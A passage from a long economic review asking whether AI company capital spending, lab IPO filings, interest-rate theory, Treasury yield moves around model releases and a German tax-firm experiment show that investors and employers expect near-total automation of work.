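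Only the first 5 points come from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and they assumed any new jump would be as large as the first. With a 10% chance of a further jump each year, the average extra growth by 2030 would be about 9 points instead of about 26. The headline range therefore describes what could follow if progress continued, and it would be wrong to say the companies have bet on 58 points.

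For the years after 2030, the estimated chance of a jump is based on share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of the share price. If investors require a return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a 2.7-fold jump would produce that expected growth in the AI sector. This step is shakier because most companies in the index don't build AI, and many pay their shareholders partly by buying back shares, so dividends understate what shareholders receive.

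Wachter and Wachter also modeled Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in all. That is 22 times the output they expect from the AI sector at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take three more jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario. In the model, companies confident of reaching that level within a few years would spend far more than the five companies do now. But their lower spending is only weak evidence of doubt, because the model lets companies buy as much as they want, while real companies have to wait for chips, power and buildings.

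### Orders from customers

The calculation assumes that spending reveals a belief about productivity. The simplest alternative explanation is that the cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are filling orders. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Revenue had grown 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and had more than doubled at Google Cloud. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing.

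A company with customers waiting to pay for computing capacity has a reason to build data centers, whatever it believes about the future of work. Executives' language fits this explanation. Fitzgerald counts their mentions of superintelligence on earnings calls, and in October found none at Amazon or Google. Meta is a partial exception, since it has a division called Superintelligence Labs and sells no comparable cloud service. But it talked to investors about the cost of running Muse, its personal agent, which it expects to make ten times more efficient within a year.

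But some of the largest orders come from the labs. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to use seven gigawatts of its computing capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A cloud company can treat such a contract as ordinary demand, but the lab signed it because it expects AI to do much more work than it does today. The spending then still reflects the lab's expectations, even though the cloud company reports the capex. If the lab is wrong and can't pay, the cloud company is left with the data centers.

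### Fear of building too little

Executives have also said that they would rather spend too much than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence.

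Pichai's reason applies to any promising product. Suppose an extra $50 billion of capacity would be a total loss if demand were weak, and lacking it would mean missing $300 billion in profit if demand were strong. Building is the better bet if the chance of strong demand is above 50/350, or one in seven. If half of the capacity would be useful even with weak demand, the threshold falls to one in thirteen. A company can therefore spend heavily on an outcome it considers unlikely. Zuckerberg's reason does depend on very capable AI arriving fairly soon, but not on a belief that it will take over nearly all jobs, and he too described a risk rather than a certainty.

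Amazon's Jassy called the growth of AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity." He said in October that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not last that long.

The same fear can make the companies as a group build more than they can use. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that each firm in a winner-take-all research race invests as if it might capture most of the market. Wachter and Wachter redid their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, to see whether this could explain their estimate. The implied jumps are 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

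Those numbers are still large, but the check is mostly inconclusive. Suppose two cloud companies each have $100 billion of equipment, and each doubles it because it expects to win the other's customers. The formula would imply that both believe productivity has doubled, even though neither expects any new demand. Oracle, which started from a small share of the market, may be expanding partly for this reason.

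### Money that goes around

Some of the demand may come from the industry itself. Amazon, for instance, both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on renting that company's computers, the company can report $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. It can then order more chips from a chipmaker, which may in turn invest in the lab. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls this "Big AI's circular economy".

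When a cloud company invests in an AI lab that spends the money on the company's computing, no one involved has to believe in near-total automation. The cloud company only has to think that its shares in the lab, together with the sales, are worth more than the computing it provides.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that circular finance isn't the main source of its current revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on computing. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, about 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied a quarter of its revenue. No customer accounted for more than 10%, although the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Some of these customers may themselves depend on investors' money. Circular finance better explains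 the contracts Anthropic has signed for later years, which its current sales can't cover.

### The possibility of a bubble

Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies what managers believe, and that managers can be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers came to need. If AI raised productivity less than the companies expect, customers wouldn't pay for more of it, share prices would fall, some borrowers would miss interest payments, and the buildout would be, in Wachter and Wachter's words, "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

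The cash figures give some reason for concern, and so does the accounting. A company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of servers over six years records about $17 billion a year, but if the servers are obsolete after four years, the true cost is $25 billion a year and the company has overstated its profits. But customers are paying and the cloud companies can't meet their orders, which wasn't true of most of the unused fiber. Investors also don't approve of all the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day in October after its search revenue grew more slowly than expected and its profits missed forecasts, even though its cloud business grew.

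Overbuilding wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. American railroads grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Owners abandoned roughly 63% of it, but only decades later, after cars and highways had taken the traffic. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Wachter and Wachter see the railroads as the closest precedent for AI. The comparison is less reassuring for chips, because a chip that sits idle for four years loses most of its value, while track that stood half empty in 1890 could still carry freight in 1910. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but they make up only about a third of Alphabet's spending on infrastructure.

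People in a bubble may sincerely expect near-total automation, or they may only expect to sell their shares at a higher price, and spending looks the same in both cases. For the cloud companies, the most important explanations seem to be customer orders and fear of missing demand, neither of which requires a belief in near-total automation. Such a belief could matter more at the labs, which have promised to buy computing that their present business doesn't justify.

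### What the labs tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a document called an S-1, which describes its business and risks. OpenAI submitted one confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and by late October observers expected it to list in 2027, so its investors have seen no public version. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and listed its shares in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*).

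In August, before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion (cited in Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*), which is half of the world's wages. Fortune (2026) reported that a company like Anthropic could arrive at such a figure by adding up the value of all the human labor its systems might replace in law, accounting, engineering and similar fields. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Fortune that if Claude completes a piece of work from start to finish, the market for it "is essentially the labor market for that work output".

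SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, estimated a similar market size using a different method. Its S-1 from May, which Wachter and Wachter examined, puts the market for AI at $26.5 trillion. Of this, $22.7 trillion is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, including everything that existing software and internet companies already sell. They treat the figure as a ceiling, not a forecast. It is compatible with AI replacing a great many workers or with AI replacing other software.

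The size of a market also doesn't show how much of it a company expects to win, or how soon. As with executives' forecasts, companies have reason to inflate these figures to attract investors. Even a warning can help attract them. ION Analytics, a financial news and data provider, observed that Amodei's essay about the loss of entry-level office jobs was also "a terrific sales pitch" for a company about to list its shares.

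The long section on risks has the opposite bias, since a company that leaves out a danger may be sued if it materializes. Anthropic's runs to more than 90 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. Anthropic also lists job losses, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it presents these and the other harms only as financial risks to itself. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second statement on the harm to everyone else.

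The passages on computing are more revealing, because they concern decisions Anthropic has already made. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic admits it has underestimated its computing needs and warns that overestimating them would leave it paying for idle equipment. Customers can cut their use quickly, while Anthropic's commitments last for years. If it failed to meet some of them, lenders could demand early repayment of its debts. Anthropic accepted these terms because, according to its filing, its success depends largely on having the best frontier models.

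In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If this reading is right, Anthropic has told its investors that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers and that someone else will get there if Anthropic doesn't. Both beliefs make racing attractive. Automating research is much narrower than automating all work, though Anthropic's leaders may well expect one to lead to the other. Anthropic also has some room to act against its investors' interests. According to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance investors' profits against a public benefit purpose, and its seven founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

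### Different beliefs at the same price

Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation does not by itself show whether investors think the company could automate all work. If they value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need to earn $60 billion a year, or 0.1% of the world's wages, which a successful software company could do. But $1.5 trillion is also a fair price for a company with no other prospects and a 13% chance of automating all work ten years from now, if success let it keep 5% of the world's wages permanently and investors discounted the future at 10% a year.

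Capital spending has the same problem, because companies build for what they think might happen as well as what they think has happened. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another productivity jump in the following year raises the amount of capital worth owning by 78% before any jump occurs. Spending that seems to imply a 2.7-fold rise in productivity would therefore also fit a rise of about 1.5 times combined with an even chance of a further 2.7-fold jump. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the size of a jump from its probability.

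Spending on data centers also does not show what the companies expect to happen to workers, because the same chips can help an accountant, replace one or select advertisements. Wachter and Wachter assume that wages adjust smoothly and do not forecast employment.

The spending is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will add less than 1% to productivity in a decade. If that view is right, five of the world's most profitable companies are either badly mistaken or building mainly to take customers from each other. Either is possible, but the spending shows that the companies expect AI to be a very large business.

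How far a company builds ahead of its orders can help show whether it believes in near-total automation. A cloud company confident that it was coming would want far more capacity than its customers had asked for, and would accept that some of it might stand idle for years. Microsoft is still building behind demand, with late deliveries and customers waiting. Anthropic has committed much further ahead of its revenue, with $441 billion of payments that it can't cancel. But if its revenue kept growing at 45% a quarter, as it did in the summer of 2026, it would catch up with those payments within about two years, long before such growth required AI to do nearly everyone's job.

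## What interest rates should do and what bond markets did

Spending on data centers shows what a few companies expect from their own products. Far more people buy government bonds, and anyone who lends to the United States for thirty years has to guess how rich and how safe the world will be when the loan is repaid. If investors thought near-total automation was likely within that time, interest rates should reflect it, though economists disagree about whether rates would rise or fall.

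### Why expecting riches or death raises rates

A bond promises fixed payments, so its yield, the yearly return at its current price, falls when its price rises. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have little use for savings. Either expectation reduces the money available to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth could raise or lower their value.

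The simplest version of the argument is the formula

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (including their chance of dying), g is the yearly growth of their consumption, and σ is their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the rate would be 16% if σ were 2 and 61% if it were 0.5.

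Uncertainty about growth, however, lowers interest rates, because people who fear a bad outcome save more. If σ is 1 and the variance of growth is V, the rate falls by V/2, so a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower it by 2 points. Growth might also fail to raise rates if people cared only about consuming more than their neighbors, or if new goods invented by AI kept extra money as useful as before.

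Chow and colleagues checked the theory against inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Expected growth was also linked to real rates in professional forecasts from 89 countries. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of these economies, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size at such high growth.

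At the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that markets were not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence, though an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centers, which probably raises rates whatever investors think about the distant future. In the January 2023 forum post where they first made their argument, Chow and colleagues wrote that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

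Investors could also give explosive growth a modest chance without raising rates much. A 30-year bond is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is vastly richer or dead when it pays out. If the real rate starts at 2%, a 10% chance of such an outcome would lower the bond's price by about 10%, but raise its yield only to about 2.4%. A 50% chance would raise the yield to about 4.4%. On this theory, rates of 2.75% are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

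### A savings contest

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a reason to save more. In this model, every household knows that transformative AI may arrive, but not when. When it does, AI takes over all human work at once. The total amount of labor stays the same, but its wages now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment:

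lᵢ = (kᵢ/K)^λ / ∫(kⱼ/K)^λ dj

Here lᵢ is the AI labor that household i controls, kᵢ is its wealth and K is the average wealth. The integral is the average of (kⱼ/K)^λ over all households, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to the total. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would distribute AI labor this way.

The parameter λ measures how sensitive the division of AI labor is to wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each worker an AI replacement and let the worker keep its wages. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labor. Very high values come close to winner-take-all. If there were only two households, one twice as wealthy as the other, the richer one would get half of the AI labor if λ were 0, two thirds if it were 1, four fifths if it were 2, and 94% if it were 4.

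Suppose many households have $100,000 each, and λ is 1. A household that saves an extra $10,000 before AI arrives will permanently control about 10% more AI labor than the others. But every household has the same reason to save, so they all give up consumption and each ends up with the share it would have had anyway. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two labs.

Extra saving usually lowers interest rates, and in the model it does lower the return on capital such as buildings and machines. The interest rate on loans nevertheless rises, because only capital counts toward a household's share of AI labor. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that claim and wants to be paid for it. If capital earns 3% a year and the claim is worth another 7%, nobody will lend at less than 10%. The formula for the value of the claim is

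p·(λ/k)·Σ βⁱ·wₜ₊ᵢ·u′(cₜ₊ᵢ),

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital and wₜ₊ᵢ is the wage that AI labor earns i years later. The factor βⁱ discounts for the wait, and u′(cₜ₊ᵢ) is the value to the household of a little more consumption at that time. If λ is 0, the claim is worth nothing and the contest disappears.

Maresca took the chances of arrival from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. These are the resulting rates in the first year:

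| Sensitivity to wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from having a contest at all. Making it fiercer adds much less.

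These figures depend on strong assumptions, including a fixed supply of AI labor, which means one household can gain only at another's expense. In practice, companies can buy more chips and run more AI. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) assume that investment can expand the supply of AI labor, as it does with machinery. A household that arrived late could then still buy some, so early wealth would matter less.

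Maresca also assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year once AI arrives, which is why the 30-year rates are well above 3% even without a contest. This growth matters less for the contest itself because, in the version of the model behind these figures, faster growth raises the wages of AI labor but makes each extra dollar less valuable in about the same proportion. Households' patience matters more, since they discount the future by only about 1% a year and so place a very high value on a permanent claim on wages.

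*Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* assumes that all households start with the same wealth and believe the same forecasts. Maresca concedes that these forecasts probably differ substantially from what the average household expects. The model's households also begin by saving about 80% of what the economy produces, a rate the paper calls extreme. In a forum post, Maresca says that the paper makes no strong claims about welfare, and that the extra capital would eventually raise consumption even if transformative AI never came.

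The actual 30-year real interest rate is 2.75%, while the forecasts imply 12% or more with the contest and 5.7–7.2% without it. Savers evidently aren't behaving like the households in the model. The contest is a good explanation of why someone who expected near-total automation might try to get rich first, but it doesn't explain today's interest rates well.

### How the same expectation could lower rates

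A year later, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion. In the 2026 model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

If AI moves wealth toward shareholders, the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may gain little, or may lose wages. The interest rate then depends on how fast these savers expect their own consumption to grow. Suppose they discount the future by 1% a year, σ is 1, and they expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year. The formula from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish then gives a real interest rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

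A low interest rate could mean that investors don't expect near-total automation, or that bond buyers expect it and are worried. Looking at how bond prices change after AI news can help, because it removes some of the other influences on the level of rates.

### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released models. At some maturities, yields fell by more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years by about 2%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

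The falls mostly began in the two or three weeks before a release, which may be because some people had early access to the models. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release.

They then sorted the releases by how a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed around each one. To count as general AI, a system had to pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases, and yields fell clearly around those. It moved later around 13 others, where yields showed no statistically significant change.

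Many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the pattern could be a coincidence. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same year 5,000 times and counted how often the changes were as large as the real ones. This would be misleading if labs time their releases in response to each other, so in another test they kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The table gives p-values (the chance of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect), adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

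| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier and weaker for all 30 releases together. Doubling the smaller p-value, to allow for having tried two windows, gives 0.014 for the 17 and 0.078 for all 30 in the test with random dates. Bigger moves in the forecast also went with bigger moves in yields over the shorter window, but not the longer one.

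A few unusual events could also have produced the result. For example, GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they dropped any one date, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the falls statistically insignificant. For longer-term bonds, the falls around the 17 releases remained significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. They also remained significant when the comparison dates came from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. These checks make coincidence much less likely, but it is still possible because there are only 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

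Oddly, yields didn't rise when the forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI of human-level intelligence will exist before 2040, the average answer rose by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases, but also by 0.5 points around the other 13. The explanation is plausible but rests on few observations, because the answer had already passed 95% by the fall of 2023 and could barely rise after that.

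The size of the falls is harder to explain, because thirty falls of ten basis points add up to three percentage points, yet by March 2026 real rates were the highest in at least twenty years. Either other forces pushed yields up by more than the releases pushed them down, or investors later reversed some of the falls, or the method exaggerates the effect of each release.

### Bad news, or good news for someone else

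When an earlier version of the paper appeared, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". In the revised version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since progress towards it seems to move the prices of assets not directly connected with AI. Their evidence supports this moderately well. But transformative AI is a broader idea than near-total automation, and the falls have at least four explanations.

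If everyone shares in growth, as in the formula, falling real yields mean that investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, and all thirty releases together by 1.47 points. Someone who expected 2% growth before the releases would have expected about 0.5% after them. It's hard to see why AI that was better than forecasters had expected would cause such a drop. The drop would also conflict with the jump in productivity that Wachter and Wachter inferred from spending on data centers. The S&P 500 showed no clear change around the releases, though it might have if investors had become more pessimistic.

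Investors may instead have come to think AI is less likely to make money stop mattering, whether by killing everyone or by making everything abundant. For this alone to explain the falls, the yearly chance they saw of such an event would have had to drop by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total, so it must have started at 2.93% or more. A yearly chance of 2.93% adds up to 59% over thirty years, and it is hard to believe that bond investors thought the chance was that high in 2022.

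The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also count against this as the only explanation. Extinction or abundance would make both worthless, so a change in the chance of either outcome should affect both prices in the same proportion. If the chance that money still matters in twenty years rose from 90% to 91%, both prices would rise by 1.1%. But ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of about nine years and above, though the result was only marginally significant at the shorter end of that range.

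The wealthy-saver explanation is consistent with investors being optimistic about growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little or lose from AI, so they save. The economist Ricardo Caballero describes a milder version, in which rich households own most of the assets that gain from AI and save much of the increase. These savings go into safe bonds and lower yields, even if most people are getting richer. If so, good news about AI should raise the value of the companies that will profit from it. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which is some evidence against this explanation. It isn't decisive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private throughout the period, so much of any gain may not have reached the stock market.

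### Faster growth and safer government debt

The remaining explanation is that faster growth makes the US government better able to pay its debts without inflation. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. According to Congressional Budget Office figures, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years, revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, on programs such as Social Security and Medicare, would fall by only $43 billion.

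They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt, which was $32.1 trillion. An extra half point would leave the debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%. They allow for the rise in real interest rates that faster growth would normally cause, but still expect bondholders to gain.

On this account, a small change in beliefs could explain the bond market's reaction. Kung and colleagues say in one passage that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower yields by 70 basis points, and in another that it would lower them by 101. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. To produce that fall, investors would only have had to raise their growth forecasts by about 0.01 points per release. Thirty such changes would add up to about 0.3 or 0.4 points, which is easier to believe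 than a collapse in expected growth.

But traders may not react so strongly to the government's finances. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025), in *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, studied how yields responded when the Congressional Budget Office published the cost of proposed laws. They found that a deficit increase of 1% of GDP raised the 10-year yield by about 0.75 basis points if it happened once, and by the equivalent of 6.75 if it persisted. At the latter rate, a fall of 9 basis points would require a lasting deficit reduction of about 1.3% of GDP, or roughly $400 billion a year. Traders are unlikely to expect that from one AI model. The comparison is rough, because growth affects the budget for longer than most laws do, but it suggests that the fiscal effect explains only part of the falls.

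Andrews and Farboodi also found little change in the price of insurance against a US default. This is weaker evidence against the fiscal explanation than it seems, because Kung and colleagues don't give the chance of an outright default a separate role. They attribute the yield falls they predict to lower expected inflation, a smaller reward for the risk of holding long bonds, and investors' willingness to pay more for bonds that are easy to trade. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an analysis by a large bond investor, estimates that the reward for holding long bonds accounts for about half of the fall in yields around releases. That fits both the fiscal explanation and a general rise in demand for safe assets.

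The fiscal argument has another weakness if nearly all jobs are automated. Tax revenue rises with growth mainly because people's incomes rise too, and people without jobs pay little income tax. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* warns that income could move from workers to owners of capital, who may pay lower average tax rates, and that the government might have to support people who lose their jobs. Congress could also use up the gain. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

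Estimates suggest that these problems would shrink the gain but not remove it. A Yale team cited in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) projects federal debt of 118% of GDP in 2035 without an AI productivity surge. With a surge that drives people out of the labor force, debt would be about 108% if the government paid each of them $5,500 a year and 112% if it paid $42,000. The most severe scenario in Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) combines permanent job losses with a shift of income almost entirely to owners of capital. According to The Center Square, debt in that scenario would be around 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with 175% in the official baseline. Bondholders could therefore gain even if many workers lost their jobs.

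### Open models moved yields the other way

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning that the companies keep the inner workings secret and charge for access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Its sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13–18 basis points around closed releases but rose by 11–15 around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

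The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the normal trend. Björkegren also tested whether the difference arose because the open models were weaker, further behind the leaders or more often Chinese. None of these explained it, and neither did the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved. That last result is in some tension with the importance of the forecast in Andrews and Farboodi's work, although mixing open and closed releases could hide its effect.

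These results fit the wealthy-saver explanation better than any explanation based only on how capable AI is becoming. Capability alone makes them hard to explain, since open and closed models use similar technology. An open model lets many businesses share gains that would otherwise go to the few companies that own a closed one, so it would add less to the savings of the rich. Businesses might also borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would push rates up.

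The fiscal explanation fits less well, because an open model that made the economy more productive should also raise tax revenue. But another of Björkegren's results supports it. Around closed releases, the yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds fell by only 7–10 basis points, so a bit less than half of the fall in ordinary yields seems to come from inflation. That is close to the 39% implied by Kung, Lustig and Paron's calculation. Both effects may contribute, or the dates of open and closed releases may differ in some way unrelated to AI.

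### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something besides lower yields.

| Why yields fell | What else should happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Growth forecasts and share prices fall | No clear change in the S&P 500 |
| Extinction or abundance looks less likely | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds gain in the same proportion | Ordinary bonds gained more at long maturities |
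| Gains go to wealthy savers | AI companies gain value, and safe bonds in other countries gain too | No clear change in Nvidia's shares, but yields rose around open releases |
| US debt looks safer | US bonds gain on other countries' safe bonds | No clear change in default insurance, but expected inflation fell around closed releases |

Comparing American government bonds with German or Swiss ones would help distinguish two explanations. Rich savers looking for safety would buy all of them, whereas higher American tax revenue should mainly help American bonds. Records of who bought Treasuries around each release could show whether wealthy households and their funds were responsible. Researchers could test whether investors had become more pessimistic by asking them for growth forecasts before and after a release.

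Researchers could also use the models released in 2026 to run a test on new data, if they decide in advance which releases to include and how long a window to use. Bond prices could still show only what investors expect for growth, inflation and risk. Yields could be the same whether AI makes workers richer or replaces them while the government taxes the owners of AI, so researchers would have to ask investors directly what they expect to happen to jobs.

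## Experiments and surveys on employers and workers

Researchers have asked employers and workers what they expect AI to do to jobs. They have also given some employers new information about automation to see whether it changed their plans.

### German tax firms and what software can do

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) ran such an experiment in Germany. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they emailed the country's licensed tax advisors at more than 80,000 addresses and received 1,736 usable responses. The median firm had nine employees.

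Researchers first asked respondents what share of the core tasks in four jobs machines could already do, then randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw only their own estimates again. The other three also saw figures from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency for the two junior jobs, the two senior jobs or all four. The institute's figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors. Almost every respondent had guessed lower for clerks, and 89% had guessed lower for auditors.

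Random assignment allows this study to provide evidence about cause. Employers who expect a lot of automation may also run larger firms, use more software or have faster-growing sales, and any of these could explain why they expect higher profits. Forecasts and spending records can't separate these influences. Dividing people at random makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, except for the information they receive. If their plans differ by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference.

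To turn this into the effect of a typical change in beliefs, Brüll and colleagues calculated

effect = Σ βₒ·Δₒ,

where o is one of the four jobs and Δₒ is the average rise in respondents' estimates for that job when they saw all four figures. The rises were 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisors and 9.3 for auditors. The factor βₒ is the change in an outcome for each point of belief, estimated only from the changes in belief that the random assignment caused.

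| Outcome | Average without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear change |
| Planned dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear change |
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
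| Firms planning further training | 76% | +5 points |
| Firms planning to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |

The employers expected to make more money from the same staff and share little of it. A government schedule fixes many of their fees, so the extra revenue would have to come from serving more clients per hour. The employers also became more likely to expect new tasks, such as writing instructions for AI (up 4.8 points) and working with legal technology (up 3.9).

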